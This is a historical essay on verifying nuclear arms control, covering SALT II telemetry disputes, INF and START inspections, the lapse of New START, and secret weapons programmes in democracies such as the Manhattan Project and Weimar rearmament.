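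The State Department summarized some of the cases in a report that the committee printed with the hearing. In 1973 American intelligence noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If they were for missiles, they violated the freeze. Moscow replied that they were underground control posts, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 after studying further intelligence. The Soviet Union complained about large shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. The United States said the shelters protected against the weather but eventually reduced their size by almost half. Moscow could read about the Minuteman program in American publications, but it still wanted a clear view of the silos from space.

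### Missile tests and encrypted telemetry

Satellites were much less useful for checking limits on a missile's performance. During a test flight, instruments on board measure quantities such as acceleration and fuel flow and radio the readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. A rival who intercepts the telemetry can work out how much the missile weighs and how large a load it can carry.

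Analysts can calculate a missile's mass by dividing its thrust by the acceleration that the thrust produces. If a rocket stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second and expels the gas at 3,000 meters per second, its thrust is 100 times 3,000, or 300,000 newtons. If the missile's instruments show that this thrust is accelerating it at 60 meters per second squared, its mass is 300,000 divided by 60, or 5,000 kilograms. Repeating the calculation when the engine shuts down gives the mass of whatever is left, including the warheads. Radar can also measure the acceleration, but a missile with twice the mass and twice the thrust would fly in the same way. Fuel-flow readings help analysts distinguish between the two.

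By the late 1970s Soviet engineers were encrypting some of their telemetry. This made it harder to check SALT II's limits on changes to existing missiles, including the 5 percent limit on throw-weight that Krass thought so hard to check. In the revolution of early 1979, the United States also lost its listening posts in northern Iran, which had followed Soviet test launches from close by. Senators Henry Jackson, John Glenn and Howard Baker argued that the encryption and the loss of the posts together made parts of the treaty impossible to verify.

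The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by two Ohio State University researchers, was more optimistic. They reasoned that a secret new missile would have to pass through four visible stages after the initial research: development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. They thought the real chance of detection was much higher, and that other sensors, including radars near where the warheads landed, could replace much of what the Iranian posts had provided.

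Their calculation works only if the four chances are independent. If one method of concealment could defeat the monitoring of every stage, the chance of escaping detection would be as high as 50 percent. The calculation also assumes a new missile, which needs new production lines and often new silos. An improved version of an old missile might be detectable only in its test flights, where encryption was most useful for concealment. So the researchers had strong support for their conclusion about a large secret force, but less for their conclusion about the limits that worried the senators.

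In a university quarterly, the researchers also named the Rhyolite satellites that intercepted Soviet telemetry and listed what other American sensors could detect. A government can use such details to decide which signals to encrypt. Soviet intelligence already knew about Rhyolite, however, from documents that Christopher Boyce, an employee of an American contractor, had sold it in the mid-1970s.

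As a compromise, the SALT II treaty allowed each country to encrypt its test telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. But only the country conducting the test knew for certain what an encrypted channel contained. Complaining about a particular channel might reveal which ones the Americans had been able to read, and Moscow could respond to a more general complaint by asking for details.

The Soviet government understood that its missile telemetry gave it bargaining power. According to Krass, Soviet negotiators at one point reportedly offered a limited ban on encryption in return for a total ban on cruise missiles, which they found hard to monitor. An open country such as the United States has little comparable information to trade, because budgets and hearings make much of a missile's performance public.

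Critics in the United States wanted more certainty. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published in June 1978, warned that Congress was unlikely to approve an agreement that Moscow could evade even partially. The Carter administration answered that it would detect any cheating large enough to matter militarily in time to respond. The two sides applied different standards, and no improvement in telemetry collection would have fully satisfied the critics.

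### The SALT II data memorandum

American negotiators had long argued for agreed figures as a starting point for later limits. Late in SALT II, Moscow finally provided official numbers for its launchers and heavy bombers. Vladimir Semyonov, head of the Soviet delegation, told his American counterpart that they had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history", but added that, on reflection, this might not be a bad thing. Krass took the remark from *Endgame*, Strobe Talbott's 1979 history of the negotiations.

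The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the memorandum that recorded the figures. Both delegations agreed on the numbers for November 1, 1978. Each country separately declared its own numbers as of June 18, 1979, the day President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna. The totals in the last row are sums of the memorandum's figures.

| Weapons | United States, November 1978 | Soviet Union, November 1978 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
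|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Submarine missile launchers with MIRVs | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 156 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

The treaty would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. On these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 34. In the June declaration, Moscow also acknowledged that it had equipped another 48 launchers for missiles with MIRVs in less than eight months.

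The memorandum probably added little to what American intelligence knew about the number of silos, which satellites had already counted. It was more useful for settling how launchers were classified. From above, a silo looks much the same whether the missile inside has one warhead or six, so the treaty used rules based on types of launcher. Under one rule, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, once a country had developed and tested one launcher to fire ICBMs, all launchers of that type counted as ICBM launchers. A similar rule applied to MIRVs. The official totals let both governments check whether they had classified the launchers in the same way. Giving a false figure would also have meant lying directly to a treaty partner, which is more serious than leaving an American mistake uncorrected.

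Moscow disclosed as little as it could. The memorandum gave totals without locations and left out stored missiles and warheads. In the treaty, the Soviet Union called its largest ICBM the RS-20, a name for use in negotiations, instead of the R-36M, the name its military used. The bomber count excluded the Backfire. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the plane and confirmed that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 a year. The statement identified the plane as the Tu-22M, known in the United States as "Backfire".

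Both governments had promised to update the figures when the treaty came into force, and the Standing Consultative Commission was to maintain them afterward, but the treaty never came into force. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), the Senate did not ratify it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries observed its terms until 1986. That May, in a statement quoted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), President Ronald Reagan declared that Moscow had not kept its commitments and that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on the treaty's terms. His administration counted the encryption of telemetry among the violations.

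### Who gained from the American figures

Soviet officials could read about American forces in public documents, and during the SALT talks they also heard American intelligence estimates of Soviet forces. Each figure gave Soviet officers a hint of what American satellites could detect and what they had missed.

By staying silent about its own forces, Moscow could also choose which American errors to correct. Suppose the American estimate of a force was equally likely to be 20 launchers too high or 20 too low, and a treaty required reductions to a fixed ceiling. A Soviet negotiator who knew the true number could correct the high estimate and accept the low one. On average, 10 launchers would go uncounted. That is a small advantage in a force of 2,500, and the satellites were probably too accurate for it to grow much larger. It would have been more serious for mobile missiles or stored warheads,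 which were harder to see.

The Americans had the advantage of setting the terms of discussion. Their analysts classified Soviet weapons, and the negotiators argued within those categories. Dobrynin said the Americans were much better educated in strategic theory, though it drew them into details. His own side looked at who had more missiles and insisted on reaching the same level. Soviet diplomats often repeated the same answers because they could not tell whether a new American idea was serious or an attempt to impress them.

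More information did not always solve that problem. In March 1977 Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, went to Moscow with a proposal for much deeper cuts than Brezhnev had discussed with President Gerald Ford in 1974. Dobrynin said it was no surprise, because Moscow had been hearing about it from many sources for four months and Vance had explained it to him beforehand. Soviet leaders still rejected it. They saw it, along with Carter's public support for Soviet dissidents, as an attempt to impose a new agenda, and they doubted that the cuts were a serious offer. Leslie Gelb, a State Department official, and his colleague William Hyland then worked out a compromise over lunch. It put the points already agreed into a treaty, the hardest questions into a short-term protocol, and Carter's larger cuts into a statement of principles for later talks.

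Soviet secrecy about military doctrine harmed both countries more than secrecy about numbers did. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the reunion he had worried that in a crisis a Soviet planner might persuade the leadership to strike first, though he had not expected an attack out of the blue. Dobrynin found it ironic that neither country had intended to strike first, and thought many issues could have been settled immediately if this had been clear from the beginning. He may have been too hopeful, since many Americans would not have believed a Soviet denial. But Soviet diplomats could not even begin that discussion, because nobody had told them their country's doctrine.

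The Soviet General Staff benefited most clearly from the arrangement. If an officer told Dobrynin that a certain missile was unacceptable, or that one missile was worth five of another, Dobrynin had no facts to dispute it. Because the talks could proceed with American figures, the generals did not have to share their own. American delegates who kept quiet in front of Soviet civilians helped the generals keep this advantage over them.

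## Glasnost and the inspections of the INF and START treaties

During SALT the Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors out and, until the last months, let American intelligence supply the figures for Soviet forces. By the summer of 1988 an American team was living beside a Soviet missile factory and checking what left it. The change came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and introduced glasnost, or openness. Glasnost loosened censorship and allowed public criticism of officials. Its main results in arms control were the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which cut long-range forces.

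### The first foreign visitors

A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sent the first monitors. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. That July American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, and later added two more stations. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted to show that scientists could verify a complete ban.

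The stations were also relevant to the Reagan administration's claim that Moscow had probably exceeded a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The administration's estimates depended on how well rock carries seismic waves. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the rock under eastern Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan registers more strongly than an equally powerful one in Nevada. Suppose the difference is 0.4 on the seismic magnitude scale, and a tenfold increase in explosive power adds 0.75. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overstate its power by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. Instruments inside Kazakhstan let seismologists study the local rock directly.

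Neither government fully welcomed the monitoring. When Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its explosions. The Reagan administration, which was still testing and did not want a test ban, delayed the Soviet scientists' work on matching stations near the Nevada test site.

The Soviet government agreed to admit official inspectors in September 1986, at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm on military activities in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce the decision. Under the Stockholm agreement, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Another state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and its inspectors could enter within 36 hours. The host could not refuse, but it had to accept only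 three inspections a year. American officers made the first such inspection on Soviet territory in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

In September 1987 Moscow let three Democratic members of Congress visit an embarrassing site, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. American satellites had found it facing northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet land. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide defensive missiles. Moscow said this one was for tracking objects in space. The visitors spent about four hours there and took around a thousand photographs. They found an unfinished, poorly built station that looked badly suited to directing a missile defense, and they said it was not yet a violation. The Reagan administration replied that the location alone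 broke the treaty.

The administration was right. On October 23, 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet that the radar was a plain violation, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, counts it among several cases of Soviet and Russian cheating, though Moscow corrected this one. Soviet officials later explained that a site on the northern edge of the country would have cost far more to build. The episode shows that a friendly visit can establish little about a building's purpose. Satellite images had already shown where the radar stood and which way it faced, which were the facts that mattered legally.

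### How the INF Treaty worked

Verification of the INF Treaty began with a much fuller data exchange than the SALT II memorandum, which had given only totals. Each country listed its missiles and launchers as of November 1, 1987, with the coordinates of every base, depot and factory concerned, site diagrams, photographs, and the dimensions and weight of each missile type. The State Department published the lists that December, before the Senate voted on the treaty. They covered roughly 130 sites on the Soviet side and about 30 on the American side.

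The two governments then checked the lists in several ways.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted the declared missiles and launchers | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers | Until mid-1991 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped all banned activity | After each site closed |
| Short-notice | Checked that missiles had not returned to a declared site | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five years |
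| Portal monitoring | Watched the exits of one factory in each country around the clock | Up to 13 years |

For a short-notice inspection, inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country but named the site only after they landed. The host then had nine hours to get them there. Each country was allowed 20 visits a year, but the Soviet Union had many more sites to inspect. Soviet inspectors could therefore visit about two-thirds of the American sites each year, while American inspectors could visit about 15 percent of the Soviet ones. If the Americans had chosen sites at random, a particular Soviet site would have had a 39 percent chance of at least one visit in the first three years. Satellite images improved those odds by helping inspectors choose sites.

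Inspectors could visit only the listed sites, so they could miss missiles kept elsewhere. In March 1990 the East German government disclosed that it had 24 Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Neither satellites nor inspectors had revealed the missiles, and East Germany disclosed them only after the Communists had lost control in East Berlin.

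### A factory gate and two sensors

The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile banned by the INF Treaty. It was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two had very similar first stages, and both left the factory in sealed canisters. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore watched the gates, measured every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and could look inside eight canisters a year. An equal number of Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The United States was not producing a similar missile that the treaty allowed, so the Magna inspections mattered mainly because they gave Moscow an equal right to monitor a plant.

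From early 1990, the Americans used a powerful X-ray machine at the railway exit instead of opening every canister, which would have shown them a great deal about the SS-25. The machine scanned only part of the canister, enough to measure the second stage, which differed between the two missiles.

At bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s, inspectors told the two missiles apart with a detector that counted neutrons, which the plutonium in a warhead gives off constantly. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the count varied differently along the canister. The detector did not record the neutrons' energies, which might have revealed something about the warhead's design. Both devices let inspectors check compliance while limiting what else they revealed, but only because technicians from both countries had agreed beforehand exactly what the devices would measure.

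By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s and destroyed another 72 by launching them. American crews clamped the Pershing motors in place and burned them, and sawed cruise missiles lengthwise. Each country kept the nuclear material and guidance systems from its missiles, so neither had to show the other the inside of a warhead.

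### The American retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

The Reagan administration had not expected its boldest proposals to succeed. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, persuaded the president in 1981 to propose eliminating these missiles entirely, and that one motive for such offers was to win congressional support for new weapons. Gorbachev surprised Washington by agreeing six years later.

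In March 1987 American negotiators proposed a right to inspect suspected missile sites anywhere in the other country at short notice, which officials called "anytime, anywhere" inspection. Soviet leaders had always rejected such ideas, but now they said they might accept if the rule also covered private American factories and American bases in Europe. In August the United States withdrew the proposal and settled for inspecting declared sites.

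American officials said that a total ban needed less inspection than the earlier plan, which would have let each country keep 100 warheads on missiles of this kind. This was partly true, because any missile found under a total ban proves a violation, whereas under the earlier plan an inspector would have had to work out whether it belonged to the permitted stock. But the officials had also begun to picture Soviet inspectors at intelligence stations, weapons laboratories and the plants where contractors were building stealth aircraft. Company lawyers worried about trade secrets, and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches made it doubtful that the government could promise foreigners entry to private property. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser for most of 1987, conceded that verification looked harder the more officials thought about applying it to their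 own side.

The argument continued after August. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a meeting in Miami on September 10, 1987, where Reagan's advisers brought him the unresolved points of the INF treaty, with the amount of verification first on their list. In February 1988, when officials discussed a treaty on long-range weapons, Secretary of State George Shultz told them to weigh the intrusiveness they demanded against its effect on American security.

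As in 1964, American officials feared inspection too. Private companies held many of the secrets they wanted to protect. A Soviet ministry could order its factory to admit foreigners, whereas the US government had to negotiate with companies, courts and Congress.

### What START added

START limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and, under its counting rules, 6,000 warheads. It provided for a dozen kinds of on-site inspection and kept American monitors at Votkinsk. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, lists the other parts of the system as data exchange, notifications, a ban on concealment, and full access to the telemetry from every missile test. Under SALT II, the two countries had argued over which telemetry a country could encrypt. With few exceptions, START prohibited encryption and required each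 country to give the other its telemetry tapes.

START also covered mobile missiles, which satellites cannot count when the trucks carrying them are parked in sheds. The treaty confined these missiles to small declared areas when they were not on exercises. Each country could ask the other up to seven times a year to open the roofs of the shelters at a base and leave the launchers in view while satellites passed over.

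The most sensitive new inspections concerned warheads. SALT had counted a missile as carrying the largest number of warheads tested on it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for December 9, 1987, the day after the INF signing, Admiral John Howe instead proposed to Akhromeyev that a Soviet inspector choose an American submarine and a launch tube. The Americans would then take out that missile and show how many warheads it carried. Soviet inspectors would be able to do the same with land-based missiles, and Americans would have equal rights in the Soviet Union.

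Akhromeyev called the idea excellent but had an objection. If the United States tested a missile with 14 warheads and deployed it with 10, he said, inspections would raise no problems while relations were good. In a crisis, however, the Americans could add the missing warheads, which on 50 missiles would mean 200 more. He wanted protection against what a rival could do later, which inspecting the missiles as currently deployed could not provide. He was not trying to keep foreigners out, and his own delegation in Geneva had asked to inspect ships. START eventually listed a warhead number for each type of missile and let inspectors check it, with covers over the warheads to hide their shape.

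The United States continued to rely on secret intelligence even with inspections. Nazarkin recalls that in 1991 the Americans evidently knew about a new mobile missile the Soviets were developing and tried to word the definition of a "new type" so that the missile would fall under the limits for existing types. Soviet experts realized what the Americans knew and avoided the trap.

American openness also made Nazarkin's work harder. In April 1990 the *Washington Post* printed a well-informed account of the START talks that listed Soviet concessions and left out American ones. Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party's secretary for defense, cited it in Moscow as proof that even Americans considered the treaty one-sided. He tried to have the talks stopped, but Gorbachev overruled him. Nazarkin also received a reprimand after the *New York Times* reported ideas he had discussed informally with his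 American counterpart.

Even the closed Soviet state let some of its basic science be published, and the United States benefited from it. In December 1989 Nazarkin accompanied eight Soviet scientists to two American laboratories working on missile defense. The Americans had not asked for a return visit, and he was sure that Moscow would have refused the invitation if they had. At Los Alamos the project head devoted most of his welcome to the most junior member of the group, Professor V. Teplyakov. The American particle-beam project rested on a discovery that Teplyakov had published years before.

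### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Gorbachev's politics are the most obvious explanation. Vigil (2014) argues in *Elusive Equality* that new ideas and personal relationships led him to give up the old Soviet demand for nuclear equality and make many concessions to get the INF Treaty. He also had practical reasons. He wanted to get rid of the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets from West Germany within about ten minutes, and he needed to reduce military spending. The attempt to hide the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had discredited official secrecy at home and abroad. Many of his generals disagreed with him, and a different leader might well have listened to them. Nazarkin reports great indignation in the military over the INF concessions, and Baklanov later joined the attempt to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991.

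Soviet leaders may also have had less to lose from inspection than before. In 1955, overflights would have shown a stronger rival where to aim. By 1987, satellites had been photographing Soviet silos and bases for a quarter of a century, and the Soviet Union had enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate. Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they judged the transparency–security trade-off to be mild. The INF Treaty fits this finding, because details of a missile lose most of their military value once the missile is due for destruction. The fit is weaker at Votkinsk, where the SS-25 was staying in service and negotiators had to use limited scans to reduce what inspectors could learn. Circumstances had also changed gradually. Satellites were nearly as good in 1983, when Yuri Andropov's government showed no interest in such inspections.

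Vaynman offers a third explanation. She argues in her book that political upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure of that country's intentions. A state that is convinced its rival will cheat sees no point in a treaty, and a state that trusts its rival can do without inspectors. A state that is unsure may find a treaty worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

In a hypothetical example, a state gains 10 from a treaty if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspectors but only 5 with them, because it finds out sooner. Inspections also expose some of the state's own secrets, which is a loss of 2.

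| Chance that the rival will cheat | Expected value without inspectors | Expected value with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | +7 | +6.5 |

At 90 percent the state should refuse both treaties, and at 10 percent it should prefer the one without inspectors. Inspection makes the difference between a treaty and no treaty only in the middle row. Vaynman places the United States there in 1987, when Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. She believes the advisers' doubts probably made the INF Treaty possible.

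Vaynman's account explains the American position well. It also explains why SALT, which Washington negotiated with a stable and familiar Soviet leadership, had no inspectors, although satellites and American fears about warhead secrets explain that too. Her evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, and she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. Gorbachev's advisers wrote in December 1986 that Reagan was in serious trouble at home after an arms scandal and midterm losses, and she infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether he had become more willing to compromise. Uncertainty about Reagan also does not explain why Moscow now accepted foreigners in its missile plants. Gorbachev's willingness to overrule the military seems indispensable to that decision, which was easier for him because exposure would now do less harm.

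### Whether openness or the treaties came first

Glasnost was under way in the Soviet press before the Stockholm agreement, so some political opening came before the arms agreements. Military secrecy lasted longer, and in military matters the treaties came before openness at home. The Soviet Union gave the United States the coordinates of its missile bases in December 1987, almost a year and a half before it published a credible defense budget and nearly two years before Shevardnadze admitted the truth about Krasnoyarsk.

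The treaties also forced Soviet institutions to share information with one another. Officials who had to declare every missile could no longer leave Soviet diplomats to learn the numbers from Americans, but the habit of sharing spread slowly. In October 1990, Soviet and American negotiators agreed that Moscow could replace certain missile silos, which it wanted to do partly because it feared losing those in Kazakhstan. Two days later, the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his American counterpart, Dick Cheney, that there were no plans to do so. Cheney returned home saying that the Russians had deceived the State Department, and two Soviet ministers had to send a formal letter to calm the dispute. Nazarkin says Yazov contradicted the negotiators only because he had none of his arms control experts with him.

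A treaty could open military sites without making the state open in general. The history of START's successor, New START, since 2010 suggests that such openness does not last once political leaders turn against it.

### What New START let the public see

START expired in December 2009, and the American monitors left Votkinsk. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START the following April. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. According to *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), written for the European Leadership Network by the former American negotiator Edward Ifft, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year. The governments classified nearly all of this information.

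Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first New START fact sheet contained just six numbers, three for each country. Public data from the old START had shown how many launchers of each type stood at each base. Under New START, neither government could publish the other's detailed data without its consent, but each could publish its own. Washington released an unclassified version of its declaration to people who asked for it, while Moscow released only the totals.

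The American and Russian governments were about equally open to each other, but their publics were not equally informed about them. American researchers had less information about Russia's forces than in the 1990s, partly because their own government had agreed to keep Russia's figures secret. An agreement between an open and a closed state can make the open state more secretive as well as making the closed state more open.

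### Suspension and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the United States wanted to resume them, but Russia refused. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on February 21, 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reported that he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before Russia returned to the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* adds that he complained about British and French nuclear weapons and Western hopes for Russia's "strategic defeat". Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped supplying data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. It still published its totals for March 2023, 1,419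 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, in a table with no Russian figures.

Russia's last declaration, for September 1, 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, which left the Americans no margin for error. The State Department (2025) reported that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this judgment came from national technical means, since no inspectors had been to Russia. Satellites and intercepts could rule out a major violation but could not show whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit.

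Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Russia's submarines have about 208 missiles, 128 of a type that can carry up to six warheads and 80 of a type that can carry up to four. The submarines would look the same from space whether the missiles were fully loaded, with 1,088 warheads, or half loaded, with 544. Under New START, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads.

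In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer before the treaty expired in early February 2026. Afterward an American official rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

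### What is known without the treaty

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the Russian stockpile in March held about 4,400 warheads, including roughly 1,796 deployed on long-range forces. The deployed figure is not comparable with Russia's treaty figure of 1,549, because the treaty counted one warhead for each bomber, while they count the weapons stored at bomber bases. They work from satellite images, parades, company publications and the year-end interviews that Russian commanders give to state media. They used to check their estimates against the treaty totals, and they expect to become less confident as those totals age. Russian sources are also becoming scarcer, because Moscow cut off foreign access to several useful websites after it invaded Ukraine.

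That same month the American command in charge of nuclear forces said that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, the first such estimate the government had published in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues raised their own estimate partly to fit it. The public figures for Moscow's arsenal are still mostly American, as they were during SALT. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official and private analysts can end up repeating one another's numbers, and that the military tends to favor the higher ones.

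Russia can monitor American forces more easily. It too has lost its inspections and notifications, but the Federation of American Scientists could describe from public sources how the United States might expand its forces. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and about half could carry three. Moscow could also read in a law passed in July 2025 that Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes the navy had closed to comply with New START, with work to begin after March 1, 2026. The United States had no other way to get the information the treaty gave it about Russian warhead loads, so it probably lost more information than Russia did when the treaty ended.

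Talks may resume. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on the subject and mentions neither data nor inspection. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps toward limits. Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, but Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

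## Secret programmes in democracies and the people who exposed them

Moscow could learn from American laws and budgets what the navy planned to do with its missile tubes after New START ended. But democracies have also hidden very large weapons programs. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, the Weimar Republic rearmed Germany in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and Israel built nuclear weapons that it has never officially acknowledged. Treaty partners need to inspect open societies largely because these societies can keep such secrets.

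### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over the American atomic bomb project in 1942, and by the end of 1945 the government had spent about $2 billion on it. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. The War Department put the money under vague headings in the army budget. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June. The rest of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of wartime spending, asked about the huge plant at Hanford. Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

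Newspapers cooperated too. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, which relied on voluntary compliance, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. A few reports slipped through. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a closed town in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, but it could only repeat rumors about the work there, and the story did not spread.

Secrecy did not keep the bomb project hidden from the Soviet Union. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, both passed information to Moscow from Los Alamos. Stalin had known about Western work on a bomb since 1942, more than two years before Truman's briefing. He learned of it mainly through spies, although Flerov had also found a clue in the silence of American physics journals.

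The public learned of the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when the US government announced the bombing of Hiroshima. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Bernard Feld, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, considered whether inspectors could detect secret weapons work by examining budgets, and he cited the project as a case in which a government had kept very large spending relatively secret. The project is weaker evidence about peacetime, because editors and members of Congress kept quiet largely for the sake of the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, objected to continuing the work after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He left Los Alamos in December 1944, but even he agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

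### German rearmament and Carl von Ossietzky

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. From the early 1920s the army evaded these limits with Soviet help. It trained pilots at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, and later tank crews near Kazan. Germany had a free press and an elected parliament, but the army hid the work from both, and from the Allied inspectors who were supposed to enforce the treaty.

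On December 3, 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, confirmed much of the story in parliament on December 16, and the cabinet fell the next day, but little else changed. The Allies wanted better relations with Germany, which had joined the League of Nations that September, and on December 12 they agreed to withdraw their inspectors at the end of January. The army's training schools in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933.

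In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by the journalist Walter Kreiser on secret military aviation in Germany. Some of his information came from the records of a parliamentary budget committee, but prosecutors still charged both men with betraying military secrets. Germany's highest court tried them behind closed doors in November 1931 and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. The court held that an illegal activity could still be a state secret. Kreiser fled to France, while Ossietzky served seven months and was released under an amnesty. The Nazis arrested Ossietzky in February 1933. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while he was their prisoner, and died in 1938. In 1992 a German federal court refused to reopen his case.

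Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, studied Weimar Germany and secret Jewish arms production in Palestine under British rule. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) concluded that people can hide such work when much of the population shares its aims. Those hiding it also learned what inspectors would overlook, and in one case put a small arms workshop inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad that the inspecting officers would not go in.

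Germany may have violated the Versailles treaty more readily than a democracy would violate most treaties, because the victors had imposed it. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, quotes a study of agreements from 1919 to 1939 which found that countries often violated imposed treaties but mostly kept those they had negotiated. Germans who considered the Versailles treaty unjust also had little reason to support a journalist who exposed violations of it.

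### Mordechai Vanunu and Dimona

Israel began building a nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. American U-2 aircraft photographed the site in 1958, and in December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. American scientists visited several times between 1961 and 1969 but never found the underground plant for separating plutonium, because the Israelis had walled off the elevators to it. American intelligence still came to believe that Israel had a bomb, and in July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that the US government assumed Israel had one or the parts for one.

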